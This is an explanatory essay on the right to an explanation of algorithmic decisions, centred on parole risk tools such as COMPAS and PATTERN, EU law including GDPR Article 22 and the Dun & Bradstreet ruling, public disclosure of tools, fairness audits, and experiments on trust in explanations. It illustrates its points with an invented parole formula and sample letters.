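In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to get or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one.

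How rare such mistakes are is partly an empirical question, and opacity makes it hard to answer. Nobody knows how many COMPAS or TIGER scores contain a mistake that the prisoner would have noticed. Rarity also seems a weak objection when an explanation is easy to give and a mistake can keep someone in prison for years. Few defendants are innocent people whom only a lawyer could save, but people don't usually consider that a reason to deny defendants lawyers.

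In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz object that explanations can make decisions worse. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. But in some decisions, the decision-maker can discover the right criteria only while deciding. Someone choosing a research director, for example, may recognise a strength that was on no list of criteria. Insisting on reasons that others can check would push the decision towards whatever is easy to write down. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require detailed explanations in particular cases.

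This is a good objection to requiring a full set of rules for every human judgement. It is much weaker when applied to a parole score, because the developers have already fixed the criteria and weights. Telling a prisoner the criteria and weights does not make the score less accurate.

London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people have to act on its advice. In one experiment Buijsman describes, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without help. With advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, largely because they stuck to their own answers when the system disagreed. The experiment shows that people can fail to benefit from accurate advice, but not that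 explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman accepts that current explanations often fall short.

Buijsman would let opaque systems support decisions as long as a human can explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, a parole board could use a black box to pick out files for a second look, then decide each case on grounds the board can state and defend. The board would have to make sure that the black box did not influence the result unnoticed. The judge in Eric Loomis's case may not have managed to do this with COMPAS.

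### The charge of a double standard

People are not very good at explaining their own decisions either. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

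Official reasons can also be too general to explain a decision. New York's commissioners refused Lawrence Bartley parole despite his low COMPAS score, finding a reasonable probability that he would reoffend. That finding mostly restated the legal test for release and would fit almost any refusal, so Bartley could learn little from it about why he had failed.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people could not meet. Nobody asks a judge to describe the brain activity behind a sentence. Appeal courts rarely question a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was honest, and a judge's stated reasons can hide the real ones. Yet in 2018 a UK House of Lords committee recommended that AI systems that substantially affect someone's life should not be used unless they could fully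 explain their decisions.

Zerilli and colleagues support some kind of right to explanation, but they object to demands for a system's inner workings. When we ask why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, we want to hear that she is saving for a house, not which of her neurons fired. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation of an algorithm's decision should be at a similar level. It could list which factors counted and how much, or state what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that he would have got the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night.

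They would allow a stricter standard for algorithms if the algorithms became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Otherwise, they think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or an algorithm decides.

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives two arguments for a double standard. The first is about design. Before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed and killed 189 people, a faulty sensor sent a false reading to the Boeing 737 Max's control system, and the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. The most important part of the explanation is that Boeing had designed the system to rely heavily on one sensor. We would leave that out if we said only that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply. We can examine and change an algorithm's design much more easily than a human brain, so we are more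 responsible for it.

Their second argument is that some algorithms have no beliefs or reasons that we could describe. Suppose a network recognises dogs partly by calculating

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. This quantity may help the network get the right answer, but it doesn't correspond to anything like the belief that dogs have four legs. A simpler model could approximate the network in familiar terms, but then nobody would know whether its reasons were the network's real ones.

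The first argument applies to COMPAS and the invented parole tool, because a weight on age is a design choice that people can inspect and change, and it affects every prisoner the tool assesses. The second argument does not apply to them, because their features have ordinary names.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill defends stricter rules for AI. He argues that people's hidden thought processes are familiar and fairly similar, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. This concern is reasonable for a new neural network but less persuasive for a weighted sum, which treats everyone with the same record alike. Louisiana's board members, by contrast, disagreed about whether a moderate score was enough to refuse someone.

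A single standard could require more openness about scores than about people. Louisiana's rule affects thousands of prisoners at once, so the TIGER formula works more like a law than like one commissioner's hunch, and governments normally have to publish their laws. A formula is also much easier to investigate, because an official can remove the revocation from a man's record and rerun the formula, but cannot make a commissioner forget it and decide again.

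### What caused a decision and what would justify it

The stocking experiment shows that people can be wrong about what caused their choices, but not that they are bad at justifying those choices. Others can check a justification without knowing what its author was thinking, as Neill-Fraser's lawyers did.

Causes still matter, because even a well-justified decision can have an unlawful cause. Suppose a parole board refuses a Black prisoner and cites his five convictions, but releases a white prisoner with the same record. The convictions might justify a refusal, but they cannot explain why the board treated the two men differently. Asking the commissioners may not help, since they might sincerely deny that race affected their decisions.

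Statistics are often better at revealing such causes. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb for hiring, by which US regulators treat a group's success rate as a warning sign of discrimination if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If a parole board released 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio would be 60%. That would be a good reason to make the board justify its practice, though it would not prove discrimination, because the groups might differ in other ways.

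Anyone can work out from the invented tool's formula what caused the refusal. To justify the refusal, the board would have to show that revocations predict rearrest, that 50% is a sensible cut-off, and that it is fair to keep someone in prison because of such a prediction.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

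Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The only passage that used the word "explanation" was a recital, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law but does not create obligations by itself.

Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Edwards and Veale noted in 2017 that this would leave out criminal risk scores that judges use only as advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency said it only calculated scores and banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a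 contract. By that reasoning, a score that automatically rules out a parole hearing would count as a decision, but one that a parole board often ignores probably would not.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

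An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency told her nothing more, but the city authority in charge of enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done its duty. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought she should get the data about her, the formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers.

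On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it reached for her. The right is meant to let people contest decisions, which is hard to do without understanding them. Even if the system is complicated, the agency therefore has to describe concisely and clearly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how.

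Sending someone a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The agency would also have to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that lost her the contract.

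If a company believes that part of the explanation would reveal a trade secret or data about other people, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to disclose to the person. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the result in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

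CK might therefore get a clear explanation but no way to repeat the calculation. The court in Vienna had worried that a company could then give false information, and CK's two contradictory results show why. To guard against this, a judge or regulator can examine what the company withholds. This resembles the order that let eight lawyers examine the COMPAS models in New York, except that there the prisoners' own side could look for errors. A regulator would need similar expertise and would have to be willing to spend time on a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

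### Two letters to a prisoner

The GDPR would not cover a European parole board's use of the invented tool, because a separate directive governs personal data that police and prison authorities use for criminal justice. Its right of access does not include information about the logic of a decision. But the tool is a convenient way to see what the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard requires. This letter would probably fail:

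> Your application was unsuccessful. Your score was 1 / (1 + e^−L), where L = −1.0 + 0.3 × (prior convictions) + 0.8 × (parole revocation) − 0.04 × (age − 30).

The letter is accurate, and a statistician would need little else to check the score. Most prisoners could not understand it, though, and it doesn't tell this man which facts the board had about him or mention the cut-off. A letter telling him that the board had "considered his criminal history and personal circumstances" would be easier to read but no better, because he could not tell what had counted against him. This one would have a good chance of passing:

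> We refused you parole because a computer program estimated that you have a 67% chance of being arrested again, and we refuse everyone above 50%. The program used three facts: your five earlier convictions and one parole revocation, which raised the estimate, and your age, 45, which lowered it. Without the revocation, the estimate would have been about 48%, and you would have passed. With three convictions instead of five, it would have been about 52%, and we would still have refused you. With two, it would have been 45%, and you would have passed. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you think we should consider something else, you can ask a member of the board to review the decision.

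He can learn from the second letter which mistakes would be worth reporting. He could work this out from the first letter too, but only if he knew how to use the formula. A board could easily send both letters, with the formula on the back for his lawyer.

Neither letter gives a reason for the 50% cut-off or for counting a revocation at all. The CJEU requires an explanation of how the data led to the result, which is mainly about causes, while Vredenburgh would also want the board to defend its rules. The court also didn't specify which changes a company must describe, so a lender could still choose the ones that make it look best, as Bob did when he told Alice about her income but not her gender.

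### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, an organisation that bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the right essential for holding companies to account and getting redress.

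Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a person took part in the decision. It also extends to criminal justice, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that authorities use to assess someone's risk of reoffending. Systems that employers use to evaluate workers or decide on dismissals are also listed, so the right could help a teacher with a bad score. But the Act covers only "AI systems", which it defines by their ability to infer how to produce outputs, and it is debatable whether a three-feature formula would qualify.

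Amendments in 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems on this list to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, which suggests that it could apply sooner. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Someone who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 might therefore face a dispute over whether it applied yet.

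In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not by itself remove the right to an explanation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree to the change.

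### Fifty years of credit notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. An applicant is entitled to the "principal reasons" for a refusal, such as a short credit history or too much existing debt. Under Regulation B, the federal rule on these notices, a lender cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against them, and according to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

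The commentary also lets lenders choose how they select the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those who only just passed, and report the factors on which he did worst. Suppose the invented parole board had to send such a notice. In the table below, the first comparison gives the 45-year-old's Shapley values from earlier, with all applicants as the reference group. The second compares him with those who only just pass. They average two convictions and 30 years of age, and half have had a revocation.

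| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Five convictions | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| One revocation | +0.64 | +0.40 |
| Aged 45 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

The main reason is the revocation in the first column and the convictions in the second. This makes little difference here, because the notice would list both. But if the model used forty features and the notice had room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison could determine whether the applicant is told about a factor.

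Colorado's legislature used the same idea in a 2024 law on AI. As passed, the law required companies to give people the principal reasons when a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision to deny them something important, such as a job or a loan. Legislators postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

Credit notices support Vredenburgh's claim that institutions can afford to give explanations, since lenders have sent them for decades and still make money. They are weaker evidence that explanations help the people who receive them. Edwards and Veale cite finance and credit as industries in which rights to transparency have not necessarily led to justice or effective remedies. An applicant whose notice lists "length of credit history" can see where to look for a mistake, but not how much longer the history would have to be for approval. Even if he understands the notice, the lender can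 refuse him again.

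## Disclosing data and describing a model in plain language

A credit notice or a letter to a prisoner goes to one person after a decision. An agency can also publish information about a tool, ideally before using it. Journalists and researchers can then look for faults that no single applicant could see.

### What each disclosure makes possible

The invented parole board could publish any of these:

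| What the board publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| That it uses a tool, and for what | Object to the use, or ask for more records |
| The inputs | Look for mistakes in a prisoner's file, or object to a factor |
| The weights and the cut-off | Recalculate a score and see what a correction would change |
| A description of the training data | Judge whether the past cases resemble the people the tool now scores |
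| Error rates | Compare the tool with a simpler one, or with no tool |
| Each person's score and what happened later | Calculate the error rates independently, for any group |

People need a model's weights to verify a score by recalculating it, and they need data on outcomes to test whether the scores are valid by measuring how often they were wrong.

In *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input*, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, recommend that American criminal justice agencies disclose their models' inputs and weights and how they collect their data. They don't ask for the source code, because it would not explain a neural network, and for a simple formula the mathematics is enough.

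What a tool predicts also matters. Bliss and colleagues describe a healthcare system that treated patients' spending on care as a sign of how ill they were. People with poor access to care spend less even when they are very ill, so the system underestimated their needs and was biased against Black patients. Independent researchers found the fault because they could examine the system's logic. A tool that predicts arrests has a similar weakness, because arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

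Error rates measured in one place may not hold in another. The Public Safety Assessment, the simple pretrial tool that New Jersey used, scores defendants from 1 to 6. According to Bliss and colleagues, a released defendant with a score of 6 is twice as likely to be arrested again in San Francisco as in Kentucky or Kansas. They recommend regular audits with local data.

### Datasheets, model cards and registers

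Researchers have designed standard forms for some of this information. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the *datasheet*, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. It describes who collected the data and why, what is missing, and which uses to avoid. A datasheet for the invented tool's data would note that the records cover only people who were free and so could be arrested again. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a companion form, the *model card*, which states what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups.

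Developers fill in these forms themselves, often before they know how customers will use the model. In 2018, a model card for TIGER could have accurately listed its purpose as matching prisoners with services. The card would not have stopped Louisiana's legislature from using TIGER six years later to keep people from parole hearings.

A *public register* lists the tools that government bodies use. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, each record should include a short summary for the public and a longer technical section on the data, the model and the role of staff. The standard became compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

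Canada's federal government requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into use, and then to publish the results. The answers to about a hundred questions place the system at one of four levels, which determine the department's duties. At the two highest levels, a human has to make the final decision. Like the British standard, the assessment relies on honest answers from the department that wants to use the system.

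### California's count of zero

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of "high-risk" automated systems, defined as those that assist or replace human judgment in important decisions. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department asked 204 agencies, of which 198 responded, and none reported such a system.

That was hard to believe, because CalMatters pointed out that the corrections department was giving most prisoners recidivism scores and using COMPAS. The employment department had used a tool from Thomson Reuters to score unemployment claims for fraud, and during the 2020 Christmas holidays the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of their claims later proved legitimate. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said that agencies interpreted the law for themselves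 and that the technology department did not know which algorithms they used.

For the next inventory, the technology department met with agencies and questioned them about their answers. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use. Three belong to the corrections department: COMPAS, the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), and a system that recommends how to respond to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole. Khari Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the corrections department had already used COMPAS for at least a decade.

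Some of the new entries contain facts a prisoner could use. A CSRA score of 5, the highest, excludes him from the state's community reentry programmes and puts him in the "High Control" group for parole supervision. If he thinks an automated score is wrong, he has to appeal to the county that reported his criminal record, because the corrections department can't change it.

The COMPAS entry is less helpful. It describes the tool as a guide to prisoners' needs, based partly on a 74-question interview, and lists six areas, including substance abuse. Under the heading for contesting a result, it explains only that staff can override the result, not how a prisoner could ask them to. The entries for both tools mention validation studies, but neither gives the weights or an error rate.

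The law also leaves out the courts, the University of California, local governments and school districts, so a tool's absence from the inventory is weak evidence that nobody in California uses it.

### An empty description and a useful one

Filling in a form does not guarantee that readers learn anything. The invented parole board could describe its tool like this:

> The board uses a validated, evidence-based tool to support fair and consistent decisions. The tool considers a range of relevant factors. Trained professionals review every result, and we monitor the tool regularly for accuracy and bias.

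The same words could describe COMPAS, TIGER or a tool with completely different inputs. A prisoner could not use them to find a mistake, and a researcher could not show they were false.

Readers may also learn little from a performance figure if they aren't told how it was calculated. In October 2026, Michigan's corrections department announced a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels, developed with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation. The department expected it to improve predictions of future violence by about 30%, according to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, noted that the announcement did not explain how the department had calculated this figure. The announcement also left out what information the system uses, whether staff can override it, and how the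 department will check for bias.

Suppose Michigan's old system classified 70% of prisoners correctly. A 30% improvement could mean that the new one classifies 91% correctly (1.3 × 70), or that it makes 30% fewer mistakes and so classifies 79% correctly. If the department was measuring AUC and the old figure was 0.65, the new one might be 0.845, or 0.695 if the 30% refers to the margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing.

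The pilot began in some men's prisons on 1 December. A few days later, Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) described the pilot's goal as a 30% reduction in the risk of violence. That is different from claiming a better forecast, which prevents violence only if staff do something useful with it.

Prisoners have good reason to want the missing details. Security levels affect how freely they can move and whether they can take some courses. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform told Daily Press about a man who was denied parole because the prison had classified him as a gang member. After a review found that he had not been involved with the gang for years, he was able to join a programme and go home. The new system had nothing to do with his case, but it could make a similar mistake if it relied on an outdated record.

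Michigan says the pilot will test how well the tool performs, so it could still publish a clear measure and the results. The invented board could do much better than its first attempt too. The error figures in this version are invented, like the tool:

> We use a computer program to estimate how likely you are to be arrested again within three years of leaving prison. It uses three facts: how many earlier convictions you have, whether your parole was ever revoked, and your age. Convictions and a revocation raise the estimate, and being older lowers it. For example, a man of 30 with two earlier convictions gets 40%. If he has also had his parole revoked, he gets 60%. We refuse parole to everyone above 50%. The program is often wrong. We tested it on people who left prison before we started using it. Out of every 100 people it put above 50%, 38 were not arrested again. Out of every 100 people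 it put at 50% or below, 29 were arrested again. The program does not take into account how you have behaved in prison, what courses you have taken, how healthy you are, or whether you have a home and a job waiting for you. You can ask any prison officer for a copy of the three facts we have about you. If one is wrong, you can tell us and send any proof you have. We will check it, correct it and run the program again before we decide.

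The two examples show how much a revocation matters without requiring anyone to understand log-odds. Someone would still have to read the text aloud to a prisoner like Calvin Alexander.

The description gives percentages because labels such as "high risk" are easy to misread. Bliss and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors greatly overestimated the probabilities behind such labels. They also want tools to report when an estimate is especially uncertain, for instance because few people in the training data had a similar record. The board could add a sentence about this to the description.

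A board might not like to admit that 38 of every 100 people above its cut-off would have stayed out of trouble. But without that figure, legislators and the public can't sensibly discuss whether 50% is the right cut-off.

### Checking COMPAS without seeing inside it

Outsiders can sometimes work out the error rates. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters did this in 2016 with the Broward County records that Dressel and Farid later used. They requested public records and received the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed over two years. They kept only the people assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth to see who was charged with a new crime.

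ProPublica's reporters did not have Northpointe's model. They reported that the company gave them the basics of its formula the day before they published but withheld the calculations, which it called proprietary.

The reporters treated medium and high scores together as a prediction that someone would reoffend. For the 7,214 people they could follow for long enough, they found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
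|---|---|---|
| Of those rated medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low | 28% | 48% |

In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) concluded from the lower two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing mainly that a score should mean the same thing whatever a defendant's race. The top row shows that it roughly did.

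Both sides could be right about the figures, because recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants (51%) than white defendants (39%). Suppose a tool works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people, in that it flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In one group, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, along with 200 of the 500 who don't, so its false alarm rate is 40%. In the other group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who don't, so its false alarm rate is 17%.

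In general,

false alarm rate = T × (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, T is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and V is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If T and V are the same for two groups but p is different, the false alarm rates have to differ unless the tool never raises a false alarm. Publishing the COMPAS weights would not change this arithmetic.

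Which rate should be equal is a question about fairness. A judge wants to know how often people with a given score reoffend. A defendant who won't reoffend cares more about the chance that the tool will flag him anyway, which in Broward County was nearly twice as high if he was Black. The rates also come from recorded offences, so if the police are quicker to arrest Black people, none of the three rows measures actual crime correctly.

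The records also showed that about 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. A judge who didn't know this would probably overestimate the risk from a woman with a high score.

The audit could not show which inputs caused the racial gap, since that would have required the formula or at least people's answers. Because ProPublica had published its data, Barenstein was able to find a mistake in the audit. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years unless they had already reoffended, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This made a medium or high rating look more reliable than it was, but hardly affected the false alarm rates at the centre of the dispute.

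### Annual reviews of a federal tool

Florida's open-records law made ProPublica's audit possible but didn't require anyone to do one. For federal prisons, the First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review PATTERN, the tool it uses to rate prisoners' risk, every year. The act lets prisoners earn time credits towards early release by working and taking classes, but only those rated minimum or low risk can use the credits.

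The Justice Department published the points PATTERN assigns to each factor in 2019. Critics could see that the tool counted age at first arrest, and they objected that this would hurt Black prisoners, whom police tend to arrest younger. The department removed the factor in January 2020. It then published reviews that found PATTERN overestimated the risk that many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners would reoffend. In January 2022, NPR reported that errors had put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category.

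That April, the department moved the boundaries between risk levels for general reoffending. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the department estimated 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might now qualify as minimum or low risk. The department did not change how the tool assessed the risk of violence, which it considered an essential check for public safety.

Moving a boundary doesn't correct a bad weight, so if the tool ranked two prisoners in the wrong order, it still does. But the reviews led to changes for thousands of people within a few months, while the lawsuit over COMPAS in New York was still open after seven years. Such a review can also help prisoners who never suspected that their rating was wrong.

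### England's 2020 exam grades

The British government cancelled England's school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. Schools sent in a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked their pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual did not use the predicted grades. It calculated what share of a school's pupils should get each grade, roughly as follows:

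share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade. The term q is the share of this year's pupils expected to get it, based on their earlier exam results, and p is the equivalent expected share for the recent pupils. The term r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had.

Suppose 10% of a school's recent pupils got the top grade in maths. If q is 12%, p is 8% and r is 0.75, the share for 2020 is 13%, or about four pupils in a class of 30. The four pupils whom the teachers ranked highest get the top grade, and the fifth does not, even if she would have earned it in the exam.

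Ofqual published its method in a technical report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results. The method had lowered about 39% of the teachers' predicted grades. For small classes it relied more on those predictions, which tended to be generous, and private schools have more small classes. On 17 August the government gave in and let pupils have their teachers' grades where they were higher.

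This was remarkably open compared with COMPAS or EVAAS, but the main objection was to the rule itself. A pupil could understand exactly why she had lost a university place and still think it unfair that her grade depended on how earlier pupils at her school had done. Publishing the formula could not answer that objection and probably helped her make it.

The details also came too late for anyone to improve the method before it affected people. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts in April, but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. Outside statisticians might have spotted the advantage for small classes in time to correct it.

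### Privacy, gaming and trade secrets

ProPublica needed names and dates of birth to match scores with court records, and a check of 400 cases still found that about 4% of the matches were wrong. An agency that has both sets of records can match them itself and publish only totals. The error rates for Black and white defendants in Broward County, for example, come from eight totals, four for each group, none of which identifies anybody. Totals can reveal more about individuals when a group is very small, so an agency may have to combine some groups.

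The drawback of publishing only totals is that outsiders cannot check them. Barenstein could find ProPublica's mistake only by examining individual records. A reasonable compromise is to publish the totals and give researchers the records under an agreement to protect people's identities.

People may also use what they learn to cheat. In 2025, California's employment department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used its fraud detection tool, arguing that the answer could help criminals. The 2026 inventory names the tool and lists the location of mobile devices among the data the tool uses. That could help a fraudster, and the exact rules for flagging a claim would help more. But the state could safely publish how many legitimate claims the tool delays, which is what honest claimants most need to know.

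Gaming is much less of a concern for the invented parole tool. A prisoner can't change his age or past convictions, and if he avoids a revocation to keep his score low, that is a good result. Gaming is a more serious problem for tools that depend on interviews, because a prisoner who knew which answers lowered his score could give them. A board could avoid that by using facts it can check against records.

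Protecting vendors' trade secrets is the weakest reason for secrecy in parole. Bliss and colleagues think that tools with proprietary inputs, weights or data sources should not be used in parole. They point out that some companies already sell transparent systems and make money from the surrounding software and technical support. Transparency need not make predictions worse either. They report that COMPAS and the much simpler Public Safety Assessment, whose formula is public, both have AUCs between 0.65 and 0.70 on various datasets. An agency can require disclosure in the contract, which is far easier before it buys the tool than afterwards.

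Checking tools also costs money. When a California legislator proposed compulsory risk assessments for the state's algorithms, legislative staff estimated that they would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, CalMatters reported. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an inventory that lists no systems, or even six, unless the staff expected the state to adopt many more. Counting the errors of a tool like the invented one should cost very little, since its developers already needed rearrest records to build it.

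## Whether explanations make people trust a decision, and whether they should

Agencies often hope that explaining a tool will make people trust it more, and experiments suggest that it does, slightly. But explanations have mostly not helped people tell a tool's good advice from its bad, and in one experiment a misleading explanation produced far more trust than a truthful one.

### Attitudes and behaviour

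*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a tool will not let its user down when they have something to lose. *Reliance* is behaviour, how far people follow the tool's advice. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, found that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by watching what they do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used behaviour to measure trust as well, because critics consider self-reported trust unreliable.

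One way to measure reliance is to ask for a decision before the advice and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results when the first decision and the advice differ:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
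| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

If the first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a parole commissioner puts a man's risk at 40%, sees the tool's estimate of 67%, and settles on 58%. The commissioner has moved 18 of the 27 points towards the tool's estimate, so the weight given to that estimate is 18/27, or about 0.67.

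*Warranted trust* is trust in a system that deserves it. A questionnaire can't measure this, because it depends on the system as well as the person. Experimenters instead use cases with known answers and compare how often people follow the system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

### People who receive a decision

Psychologists who study *procedural justice*, including Tom Tyler, argue that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as whether they like the result. On this account, people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if the authority has listened to them and treated them consistently. A good explanation helps them judge whether it did.

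A grading dispute led René Kizilcec to test part of this idea. Students in a large university class had discovered that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The instructor promised a statistical correction, which calmed them. They were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and corrected grades.

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) ran an experiment with 103 people on an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade for harsh or inaccurate graders. One randomly chosen group saw only the final grade. A second group also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third group saw the final grade, the description and the original grades. Everyone then answered questions about how well they understood the grading and how fair, accurate and trustworthy it was. The table shows their average trust on a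 scale from 0 to 6. "Disappointed" students had given their own essay a grade more than two points above the one they received.

| What students saw | Not disappointed | Disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and description | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, description and original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The description removed the difference in ratings between the two kinds of student, but the difference returned when the extra detail was added. Students who got roughly the grade they expected gave similar ratings whatever they saw. The explanation therefore seems to have mattered only to people with a reason to complain, and it worked even though they had no hearing.

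Each group had only about 17 students on average, so the exact figures are uncertain. Students also read in the description that the adjustment corrected for harsh graders, and this reassurance may have affected their trust more than the information did. The description did not make anyone's grade more accurate.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found weaker effects. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer denied someone something, such as a loan or a promotion. They explained each decision in one of four ways: how much each input counted, what would have changed the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people of the same age or sex.

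In an online experiment, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and the differences were clearer. They tended to rate decisions as less fair when the explanation was a similar past case than when it described what would have changed the result. The first experiment is closer to ordinary life, since someone who applies to one lender gets only one explanation.

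Nineteen people also talked through the cases in person. Some objected to statistical prediction itself, including one whose complaint about percentages gave the article its title. Another participant said there was "no sense of negotiation". Explaining the 45-year-old's 67% would not answer either complaint.
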